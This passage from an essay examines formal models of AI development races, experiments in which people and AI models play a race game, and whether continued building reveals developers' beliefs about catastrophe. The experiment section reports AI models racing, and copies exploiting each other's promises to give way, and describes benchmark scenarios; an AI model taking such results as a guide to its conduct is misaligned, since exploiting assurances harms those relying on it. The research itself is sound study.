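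The two models also vary different things. Fudenberg and Koh raise the probability of catastrophe, which does not cancel out in Tan's model either. But the size of the catastrophe also matters to the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. With a hazard of 0.4, joint racing is worth 0.417 and joint pacing 0.4. If each firm's owners lost 0.15 in a catastrophe, in the same units and on top of their lost profits, joint racing would fall to about 0.399 and pacing would be better. Fudenberg and Koh count only the lost profits, so people who expect to die in the catastrophe should find pacing easier to sustain than these firms do.

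Hidden development can bring the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model closer to Tan's case. If a developer cannot see its rival's progress, it may have to assume that the rival is racing, and its own restraint then appears to make no difference.

Greater danger can also fail to restrain firms for a reason unrelated to their rivals. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens in their July model if risk persists after everyone has stopped, so that the system already built might cause a catastrophe at any time. A firm then stops only when the growth in its profits from further progress is below

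λ′ / (r + λ)

where λ is the present hazard and λ′ is the rate at which further progress increases it. Suppose λ′ is 0.05, r is 0.1 and progress raises profits at a rate of 0.2. With a present hazard of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.25 and the firm stops. With a hazard of 0.4 it is 0.1 and the firm continues, because it already expects to lose most of its future and has little left to protect. They call this the "nothing left to lose" effect. A developer who thinks that catastrophe is likely even if his own company stops may reason in the same way.

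### What the pacing model leaves out

Fudenberg and Koh's encouraging results depend on the assumption that no firm can win the race for good. In their model, a firm that cheats can get ahead, but its rival survives and can always retaliate. If a secret lead could let the cheater put its rival out of business or take control of it, the rival could not retaliate by racing again, just as it can't in the single-round games.

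The model has only two firms, with the same top speed and profit function, and both know the hazard and where the safety threshold is. If both believed the effective hazard was 0.4 when it was really 0.9, they would race, and each would be worth 0.345 instead of the 0.4 they could have had from pacing. Real developers disagree about how well anyone can control present systems, let alone the next ones, so two firms could each believe they were pacing while one accused the other of racing.

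Nobody in the model chooses how fast safety advances, although in reality AI companies do much of the safety research themselves. Their choices could favor either pacing or racing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same α and β, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, and only pacing remains an equilibrium. If competition drew researchers away from safety and g fell to 0.05, the cutoffs would rise to 0.95 and 1.9, and only racing would remain. Gan comes closer to treating safety work as a choice. In his main example, a verified commitment by the follower to match the leader's safety research makes cooperation more valuable and extends the agreement from about 19 months to more than 25.

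## Speed against safety when firms are many or unequal

AI companies usually divide their money, researchers and computing power between making their systems more capable and making them safer, rather than simply choosing to race or pause. A company with a rival close behind can move part of its budget from safety to speed. Competition can therefore make AI more dangerous even if every company keeps spending something on safety.

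### Trading precautions for speed

The first formal model of this trade-off in AI appeared in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

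Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity and ranges from 0 to 1. In the terms of the earlier games, e is (W − L)/(W + D), or 0.2 with W = 10, L = −10 and D = 90. Enmity reaches 1 when losing is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, ability matters much more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The team's AI also becomes more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

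s = μ / (en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is then less likely to win, and so has less reason to take precautions that matter only if it wins.

A worse catastrophe makes this race safer, because it lowers e. With two teams and μ at 0.2, the risk is 50% if D is 90 and zero if D is 900. The size of the loss cancelled out in Tan's model because a state took the danger of its rival's AGI as given, whereas here each team decides how dangerous its own AI will be. But the result assumes that a team can always make its AI completely safe by giving up some speed. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, no division of the budget would bring the risk to zero.

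### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when all the teams know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1.

| μ | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
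| 8 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 1.6% | 27% |

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the next team must set its own safety lower by Δ, the capability gap between them. Its expected payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/e without making it worthwhile for the next team to overtake. If the gap is tiny, that limit is close to zero.

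When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. With μ at 8, five teams are slightly safer than two, because it is unlikely that all five are weak. This is the one exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. Openness can be safer than secrecy. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each also knows the other's.

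These results depend on the highest score always winning, which makes a small sacrifice of safety very tempting to a team that is just behind. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add chance to a race between two states. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in the score makes victory much more likely. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, knowing the rival's capability is more dangerous than not knowing it only if an advantage of 0.1 gives a state at least a 65% chance of winning. In a less decisive race, knowing is safer, because states compete less when they find they are far apart, and those that find they are close gain too little from sacrificing safety to make it worthwhile.

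Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force, which could not check, privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. So the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. After the launch of Sputnik, by contrast, the United States sped up because it could see exactly what its rival had done. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to explain the model, so the cases don't test it.

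Fudenberg and Koh advise developers to let outsiders inspect their unreleased models, which seems to conflict with these results. The firms in their paper can respond to what they see, by slowing down together or punishing a cheat, while the players here choose only once. Openness is therefore most useful to developers that already have some arrangement to slow down. Without one, they may learn only how close the race is.

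Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the outcome. When enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses a level of safety 45% lower if both states' safety counts equally than if only the winner's counts. This is because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. In the earlier games, a second dangerous system gave a developer a reason to stop, but in this model neither state can stop, and shared responsibility makes both more careless.

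### Many firms and a fixed pool of resources

In *Racing to the Precipice*, every team has the same freedom to trade safety for speed, whatever its size. But if ten companies shared the chips and researchers that two companies have now, each would have fewer to devote to speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between the two. Putting more into speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first. Putting more into safety lowers the probability of "doom" if that firm gets there first, but delays the arrival of AGI.

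They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves the industry as a whole towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does. They also find that each firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Asked why, Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out still suffers from any catastrophe its rivals cause, so it may as well try to win.

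Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom in markets below the critical size and raises it in markets above that size.

A cruder model than theirs shows how this can happen. Let W be 10 and D be 90, and let a firm get 0 if it loses the race and no catastrophe follows. A firm that spends everything on speed has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and that chance falls in proportion to the resources it moves to safety. Firms discount the future at 5% a year. A lone firm that spent everything on speed would take, on average, ten years to reach AGI with a small budget and one year with a large one. The last column gives the expected payoff of each firm with a small budget when AGI arrives, including the chance that a rival has built it.

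| Firms | Risk, small budgets | Risk, large budgets | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 5.6% | 6.1% | −1.9 |
| 5 | 6.5% | 7.3% | −4.0 |

When there are only one or two firms, they want AGI soon and spend on speed partly out of impatience. Larger budgets bring AGI close whatever they do, so impatience matters less and they can spend more on safety. When there are three or more, each would rather AGI came later, so it holds back a little on speed to avoid hastening it. But with large budgets AGI is near anyway, and holding back gains little. The firms still want to win, so they spend more on speed.

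The critical number in this example is 2 + W/D, or about 2.1 firms. This formula holds only if firms spend something on safety. If the value of winning were five times the harm from a catastrophe, competing firms would spend everything on speed, and the critical number would be 20. Nobody knows which case applies to the real industry, because that depends on how much its leaders value winning.

Splitting a fixed pool of money among more firms raises the risk, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe. If five firms split the combined small budgets of two, each would spend about 30% on speed instead of 25%, and the risk would rise from 4.9% to 5.9%.

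This result depends on how the danger grows with the number of firms. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that adding firms makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given level of effort stays the same. If each firm's system adds its own danger, each firm may become more cautious as others enter. The total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, but for a different reason.

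### Mergers, promises and a public competitor

Limits on computing power are a popular proposal for slowing the race. By the reasoning above, they help when there are many firms but may do harm when there are few. In the example, cutting budgets from large to small lowers the risk from 7.3% to 6.5% with five firms, but raises it from 2.3% to 4.1% with one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

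Merging five firms with large budgets into two would cut the risk in the example from 7.3% to 4.8%. But even a single firm accepts some risk, because it weighs only its own losses against its own gains. A merger would also concentrate power, and OpenAI's leaders cite that concentration as a reason to welcome competition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments.

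They are more hopeful about commitments to caution than the game of chicken would suggest. In chicken, a firm that commits to caution gives its rival a reason to race. In their model, rivals respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too, and all the firms can be better off. This makes sense if firms can adjust their budgets in small steps, because a firm needs less speed to keep up with a slow rival and has less to fear from losing to a careful one.

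Gan models three laboratories that take 18 months to go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power each may use for research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between these cases is more useful than the percentages themselves.

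A rule that covers only safety budgets also achieves less than one about speed. If every laboratory in Gan's model had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the usual share, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, but each laboratory would still gain as much as before by going faster.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a case for a publicly supported project that puts safety before speed. Adding a competitor normally raises the risk, so the project would have to be cautious enough to offset that increase. Private firms might then become more careful too. The project would lose this advantage if it later came under political pressure to win.

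Safety need not come at the expense of speed, because AI companies also use their computing power to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between research, safety and customers. If the extra computing power for safety is taken from customers, the pace of research does not change. With most of the safety work done early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, within one point of the best rule Gan tested that also slows research. A company that says competition leaves it nothing to spend on safety may therefore mean that it does not want to disappoint its customers. Those customers might leave for a rival, though, and the company would then have less money for both safety and speed.

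Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may publicly support regulation because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A firm above the critical market size could honestly warn of catastrophe, ask for rules and invest billions in AGI at the same time. But in the same model, an established firm also has a less admirable reason to ask for rules, because it would gain from any that kept new competitors out.

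### A cautious leader and a laggard that gambles

Firms and states are seldom equal, and the one that is behind may see the race differently. Roussel and colleagues include this inequality in their model of two states. Their variables are the leader's advantage in capability, the size of the winner's advantage (from 0, if the loser does just as well, to 1, if the winner takes everything), the cost of a catastrophe compared with the value of a safe win, and the uncertainty about the technology. A state that pauses can still win safely, while one that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

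Roussel and colleagues chose 15% as a compromise between surveys. They report that researchers' median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These figures describe the risk from AI in general, but the model needs the extra risk from racing. The model also assumes that pausing carries no risk.

Unequal states can face two worlds besides Preemption, in which both race, and Trust, which is a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony both pause, and in Subversion the leader pauses while the laggard races. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-take-all race with low uncertainty. It counts a case as Harmony if the only stable outcome is for both to pause. The last four columns show how large the harm from a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the benefit from a safe win.

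| Leader's chance of winning at equal speed | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

If a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the two firms in the last row choose differently. When the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, which raises its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. The leader could restore its 88% chance of winning by racing too, but it would risk a victory that it will probably get anyway, and its expected payoff would fall from 0.51 to 0.45. The laggard therefore races while the leader pauses, and the chance of catastrophe is nearly 6%.

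Pausing is the leader's dominant strategy, as in the harmony game, while the laggard has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The two states differ only in their positions, since they agree about the danger, how bad a catastrophe would be and what victory is worth. A company that holds back while it leads and starts racing once a rival overtakes it may have had the same beliefs throughout, and its conduct in one position is a poor guide to its conduct in the other.

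If a catastrophe would cause a very large loss, the laggard is no longer tempted to choose speed over safety. In the running example, a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, so the game is Harmony in every row. The thresholds would change if pausing meant giving up the technology, or if full precautions still left some danger.

Fudenberg and Koh's follower also races while the leader may wait, but adds no danger until it reaches the frontier. The laggard in Subversion is dangerous because it can win from behind with a less safe system. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of states, suggests that this danger requires a fairly hostile and capable laggard, because it finds that others do not use a risky technology until they have caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the same work as showing that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity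 is low. Two companies in one country may therefore be less exposed to Subversion than two hostile powers, unless the one behind is facing bankruptcy.

### Short races and long ones

In most of these models, requiring every developer to take precautions looks attractive. Han, Moniz Pereira and colleagues, in *To Regulate or Not* (2020), find that the effect of such rules depends on how long the race lasts. In their evolutionary model, developers either follow safety precautions or skip them, and tend to copy whichever strategy has been more successful. Laboratory studies of the race also cite this work, including *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

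If one developer can achieve supremacy soon, developers who skip precautions tend to win, and under some conditions this makes society worse off. Enforcing precautions helps in those cases. If supremacy is a long way off, under some conditions taking risks brings benefits sooner and makes society better off, so enforcing precautions in those cases would do harm.

In their model, developers lose what they have gained when a disaster happens, but the rest of the world carries on. Some boldness may well be beneficial in a long race with setbacks of that kind. Nobody could benefit from boldness after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the finding about long races is a better guide to regulating ordinary AI products than to regulating superintelligence.

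## How people and AI models play the race in experiments

The formal models assume that players work out which choice benefits them most and make it. To find out what people actually do, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid volunteers to play a simple race game. They published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Other researchers have since given the same game to AI models.

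### The rules of the game

Two players each run a company. In every round they choose at the same time between "safe" and "unsafe" development, which correspond to pausing and racing. A safe choice moves the company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. A safe choice earns 1 point against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe choice earns 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. The game has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end wins 100 points, or each gets 50 in a tie.

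The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, including the prize. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that chose unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser always keeps its points.

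A single round is a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is dominant and both players earn more if both race (2 points) than if both pause (1 point). Only the risk of a setback can make racing together worse than pausing together. Over nine rounds, two players who always pause earn 50 + 9 = 59 points each. Two who always race each earn 50 + 18 = 68 points, multiplied by their chance of escaping a setback. Pausing together is therefore better only if the maximum risk is above about 13%.

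The table gives the expected points for players who make the same choice in every round. Nobody played the version with a 30% maximum, which is included for comparison.

| Maximum risk | Race alone | Both pause | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
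| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

For players who never switch between racing and pausing, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk is between about 13% and 51%, so none of the three versions in the experiment was one. Real players can switch, which adds a temptation to race just once, since that is enough to beat a rival that always pauses by half a step. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, racing once carries a 10% risk and earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for pausing throughout.

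### What people did

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their points. The prize of 100 points was worth £2.

From the second round on, participants raced 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Domingos and Han found no difference between 60% and 90%, though they had predicted that people would be more careful at 90%. The payoffs give a strong reason to expect more caution at 90%. A player who had to choose once for the whole game should pause at 60% only if the rival is at least 68% likely to pause, but should pause at 90% if the rival is at least 3% likely to do so.

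The difference between 64% and 56% is hard to interpret. Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing how people had played the other two, and about 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. To measure attitude to risk, they had each participant pick one of six gambles before the race, and those who picked riskier ones did not clearly race more.

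Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. The clearest was that people tended to follow their rivals. The odds that a player would race were roughly twice as high if the rival had raced in the previous round. Players in a stag hunt, or players who race to punish cheating, would behave this way. But some pairs may simply have raced more than others throughout. In another analysis, which allowed for such differences, the odds rose by only about a third and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

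The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In one analysis, after a round in which both players had paused, each step of lead cut the odds of racing by about 26%, so players who were behind raced more. This result was barely significant and lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just raced, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to race again. The experiment therefore only slightly supports the theory that whoever is behind will gamble while the leader holds back.

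### AI models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the rate of racing was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for Google's three Gemini models. The rate for people was 56%. Five of the seven models were small and cheap, so the results may not hold for the companies' strongest systems.

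The next table shows how often each kind of player raced at each maximum risk. The first row comes from Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in which players copy successful strategies.

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
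| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Neither people nor any of these AI models showed the sharp drop that the evolutionary model predicts between 60% and 90%. Domingos and Han could match people's behaviour only by adding a lot of random error to their simulation. The Gemini models raced less as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly changed their behaviour.

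Claude Opus 5's choices fit the simple payoffs most closely. It raced almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, and its overall racing rate of 33% implies that it mostly paused at 60% risk too. So it raced when the game was a deadlock and paused when it was a stag hunt, which is the better outcome for both players in each case. It was also playing against a copy of itself, so whenever it paused, its opponent did too.

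People varied much more than the AI models. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' opening moves into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano raced about as often as people did but played differently, with 52% of its games fitting none of the patterns. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the companies, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk.

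Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five copies of the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano raced 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Most of the theory predicts more danger with more competitors. These figures show no steady rise, but they are a poor test of the theory because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, and each model played only ten races per set of conditions.

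One sentence of instructions had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive liked risk. The boldest description raised the rate of racing by between 50 and 98 percentage points over the most cautious one, depending on the model. The rates in the table therefore describe how these models respond to one prompt, and are weak evidence of any settled attitude to danger.

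It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of the questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs.

### Safety scenarios as games

GT-HarmBench, the set of test scenarios by Cobben and colleagues, covers more kinds of game. For each risk in the MIT catalogue that involved several parties, the researchers had a language model write a story to fit each suitable game, and they kept 1,535 stories after checks. In one prisoner's dilemma, an AI company's chief machine-learning officer must decide whether to finish safety work on a system that will manage power grids or rush it out before a competitor releases its own.

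Fifteen AI models read the stories from each side and recommended an action. Cobben and colleagues counted how often two copies of the same model reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. In the first three games below, the total is nearly always highest when both hold back.

| Game | Scenarios | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2% | 98% |
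| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| No conflict (a form of harmony) | 28 | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The overall average, including two further games about agreeing on a common standard, was 61%. In the first version, from February 2026, Cobben and colleagues used 2,009 scenarios and found an average of 62%. The EuroSafeAI Lab, which worked on the project, reported cooperation in 44% of that version's prisoner's dilemmas.

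The results loosely fit the theory, since the models held back least often in the games where racing is the dominant strategy. But purely self-interested players would never cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and Claude 4.5 Opus did so 98% of the time. The wording of the stories seems to explain most of this cooperation. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and showed only the payoffs, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemmas fell from about 50% to 3% across the 14 models they could retest, and to zero for Claude 4.5 Opus.

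Claude 4.5 Opus, a cooperative model, also did much worse when Cobben and colleagues combined its choices with those of other models, reaching the best joint outcome in the prisoner's dilemmas 44 percentage points less often on average.

Promises to give way backfired in chicken, as the theory predicts. When six of the models read that the other side had signed a binding contract to give way, the share of games in which both went ahead rose from 6% to 38%. An unenforced message to the same effect raised it to 26%. Each copy had received the same assurance about the other, and each often took advantage of it. Advice from a trusted mediator worked best, raising the share of best outcomes across all the games by 31 percentage points. Here the mediator recommended the cooperative action to both sides, so neither had to give way alone.

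### Private setbacks and shared catastrophes

In the race experiment, only a winner or a player who ties can suffer the setback. When the maximum risk is 90%, a player can therefore do better by staying half a step behind and letting the rival take the gamble. In the real AI race, coming second would not protect a company from human extinction.

If one setback instead ruined both players, pausing alone would no longer be safe. At a maximum of 90%, a player who chose once for the whole game would then need to think the rival at least 12% likely to pause, rather than 3%, for pausing to be the better choice. People might therefore race more when the danger is shared, but reluctance to ruin somebody else might make them race less. The experiment cannot show which effect is stronger, and it does not test Tan's claim that the size of a shared loss has no effect on a race.

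In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested AI models in a game with a shared loss. Six copies of a model each started with 40 units and could pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, all six might lose the units they had left. The group does best to pay nothing if the chance of this loss is below 50%, and to reach the target exactly if it is above. Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four paid even when there was no risk. Several correctly identified the choice with the higher expected payoff but kept paying the same amount.

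Huynh and colleagues cite earlier work in which human groups reached the target mostly when the risk was high. So people seem to respond to a shared danger, at least when nobody can win a prize by holding back their contribution. None of these studies put people in a race with both a prize for the winner and a catastrophe for everyone.

Much of the theory about agreements is untested too. Participants in the race experiment could not talk, sign anything or hire an inspector, and they knew the exact risk, which real developers disagree about. They saw each other's moves after every round. Such openness makes joint restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, but the participants still raced more than half the time. However, unlike the model, their game had a large prize for finishing first.

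A board that answers to investors and has months to decide may also behave differently from a volunteer with two minutes for each move. The experiment shows that people can race without denying the danger, because the screen displayed each player's current risk in every round. But they were gambling with only a few pounds, so their choices are weak evidence of how someone would act if he thought he might be risking his life.

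## What continued building reveals about a developer's beliefs

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of this at more than 10% in the next ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger stated much the same belief as Coxon but did not resign.

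Many outsiders argue that a developer who believed AI could kill everyone would stop building it, so a developer who continues must not believe it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge in 2025 against Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, he called Amodei a doomer who keeps working on AGI, and concluded that he must be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt". The word "corrupt" also covers someone who believes in the danger and builds anyway, a case the simpler argument leaves out.

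The simpler argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on whether a developer that believed AI could kill everyone would stop building. In the simple games, it would stop if pausing were dominant, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, however much it dreaded the result. In a stag hunt or chicken, its choice would depend on what it expected its rivals to do. Its choice also depends on how likely it thinks the catastrophe is. A developer that puts the risk at 1% can truthfully say that AI could kill everyone, and with the payoffs used so far it would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

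### How far building should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a developer is sincere in belief, and assumes that an insincere developer would certainly build. If a sincere one would build with probability s, then the probability that a developer seen building is sincere is

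s / (s + 1)

The values of s in the table are only illustrations.

| Game the sincere developer thinks it is in | Chance that it builds | Probability of sincerity after it builds |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 95% | 49% |
| Stag hunt or chicken, rivals' plans unclear | 50% | 33% |
| Harmony | 5% | 5% |

Building is therefore strong evidence of insincerity only if the developer claims to be in a game like harmony. In a prisoner's dilemma it is almost no evidence, and repetition doesn't make it much stronger. If a sincere developer had an independent 5% chance of stopping each year, ten years of building would lower the probability of sincerity to 37%, but the reasons for building are mostly the same from one year to the next.

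The assumption that an insincere developer would certainly build may also be wrong. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has little reason to spend billions of dollars on it. If only half of such people would build, compared with 95% of believers, learning that a developer is building raises the probability that they are sincere from 50% to 66%.

### What a stated risk implies

Some developers might keep racing even if all their rivals had paused. As before, racing alone beats a joint pause only if p is below W/(W + D). A developer that would race alone must therefore value the outcomes such that

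D/W < (1 − p)/p

| Stated risk | Largest possible D/W |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 1 |

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation. A developer that would build at a 25% risk of catastrophe even if no one else were building must think a catastrophe is at most three times as bad as winning is good. It contradicts itself if it also says that extinction would be a thousand times as bad as winning is good.

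The bound needs care because the figures developers state usually cover AI built by anyone and often include disasters short of extinction. A developer that states a 10% risk may think its own system, built without competition, would carry a risk of only 2%, which would make the limit 49.

The bound does not apply to a developer that races only because others do. If the risk is 25% whether one developer races or both do, with W at 10 and L at −10, joining a rival that is already racing is worth 7.5 more than pausing alone, whether D is 90 or 10,000. A developer's stated risk therefore reveals little about its values unless the developer also makes clear what it would do if the others stopped.

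### Fear as marketing

A product that might end the world must be powerful, so talk of extinction could attract investors, and rules written in fear of it could keep out smaller competitors. Critics accuse both Anthropic and OpenAI of talking about extinction for these reasons. In Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026), LeCun says that people should not listen to chief executives, because they gain by making their products sound powerful. He was talking about forecasts of job losses, but the same incentive applies to forecasts of extinction. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei angrily denied wanting to control the industry, but his denial is weak evidence because he could have made it whether or not it was true.

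In December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely tested the theory in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* by looking at who was spreading the fear. He pointed out that nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and that nearly all had profited from the AI boom. Yet Elon Musk was the only current head of a big technology firm to say explicitly that AI could end humanity. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, compared AI to a microwave oven. Altman and Amodei had become more cheerful in public as their companies grew.

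This shows that fear is not generally good for business, but a company that sells chips or advertising is in a different position from one that must raise billions on the promise of AGI. The trend Lovely noticed has also reversed. In September 2026 Altman and other OpenAI leaders were warning of danger again, while the company was interested in selling shares to the public.

The age of the belief is better evidence of sincerity. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Sean Goedecke points out that Yudkowsky was publishing papers on the danger by 2008, long before anyone had a product to promote. Goedecke concludes that AI researchers "have earned the right" to be treated as sincere. However, he uses "AI researcher" to mean someone who thinks AI might kill everyone, so his conclusion covers only people who hold that belief and doesn't show how many of the people now running AI companies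 do.

Private messages are probably better evidence of a developer's beliefs than public statements, but they may still be written to win over a funder. OpenAI published an email from November 2015 in which Altman told Musk that the new laboratory's bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk was a potential backer who had already called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and two days later he offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide of a $1 billion commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that in those years talk of the end of the world brought in tens of millions of dollars from funders who believed in it more sincerely than the people asking for the money.

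Coxon had less to gain. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although he still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He also says that executives voice stronger fears in private and tone them down for the press. This is one person's account, but if the fears were marketing, executives would play them up in public instead.

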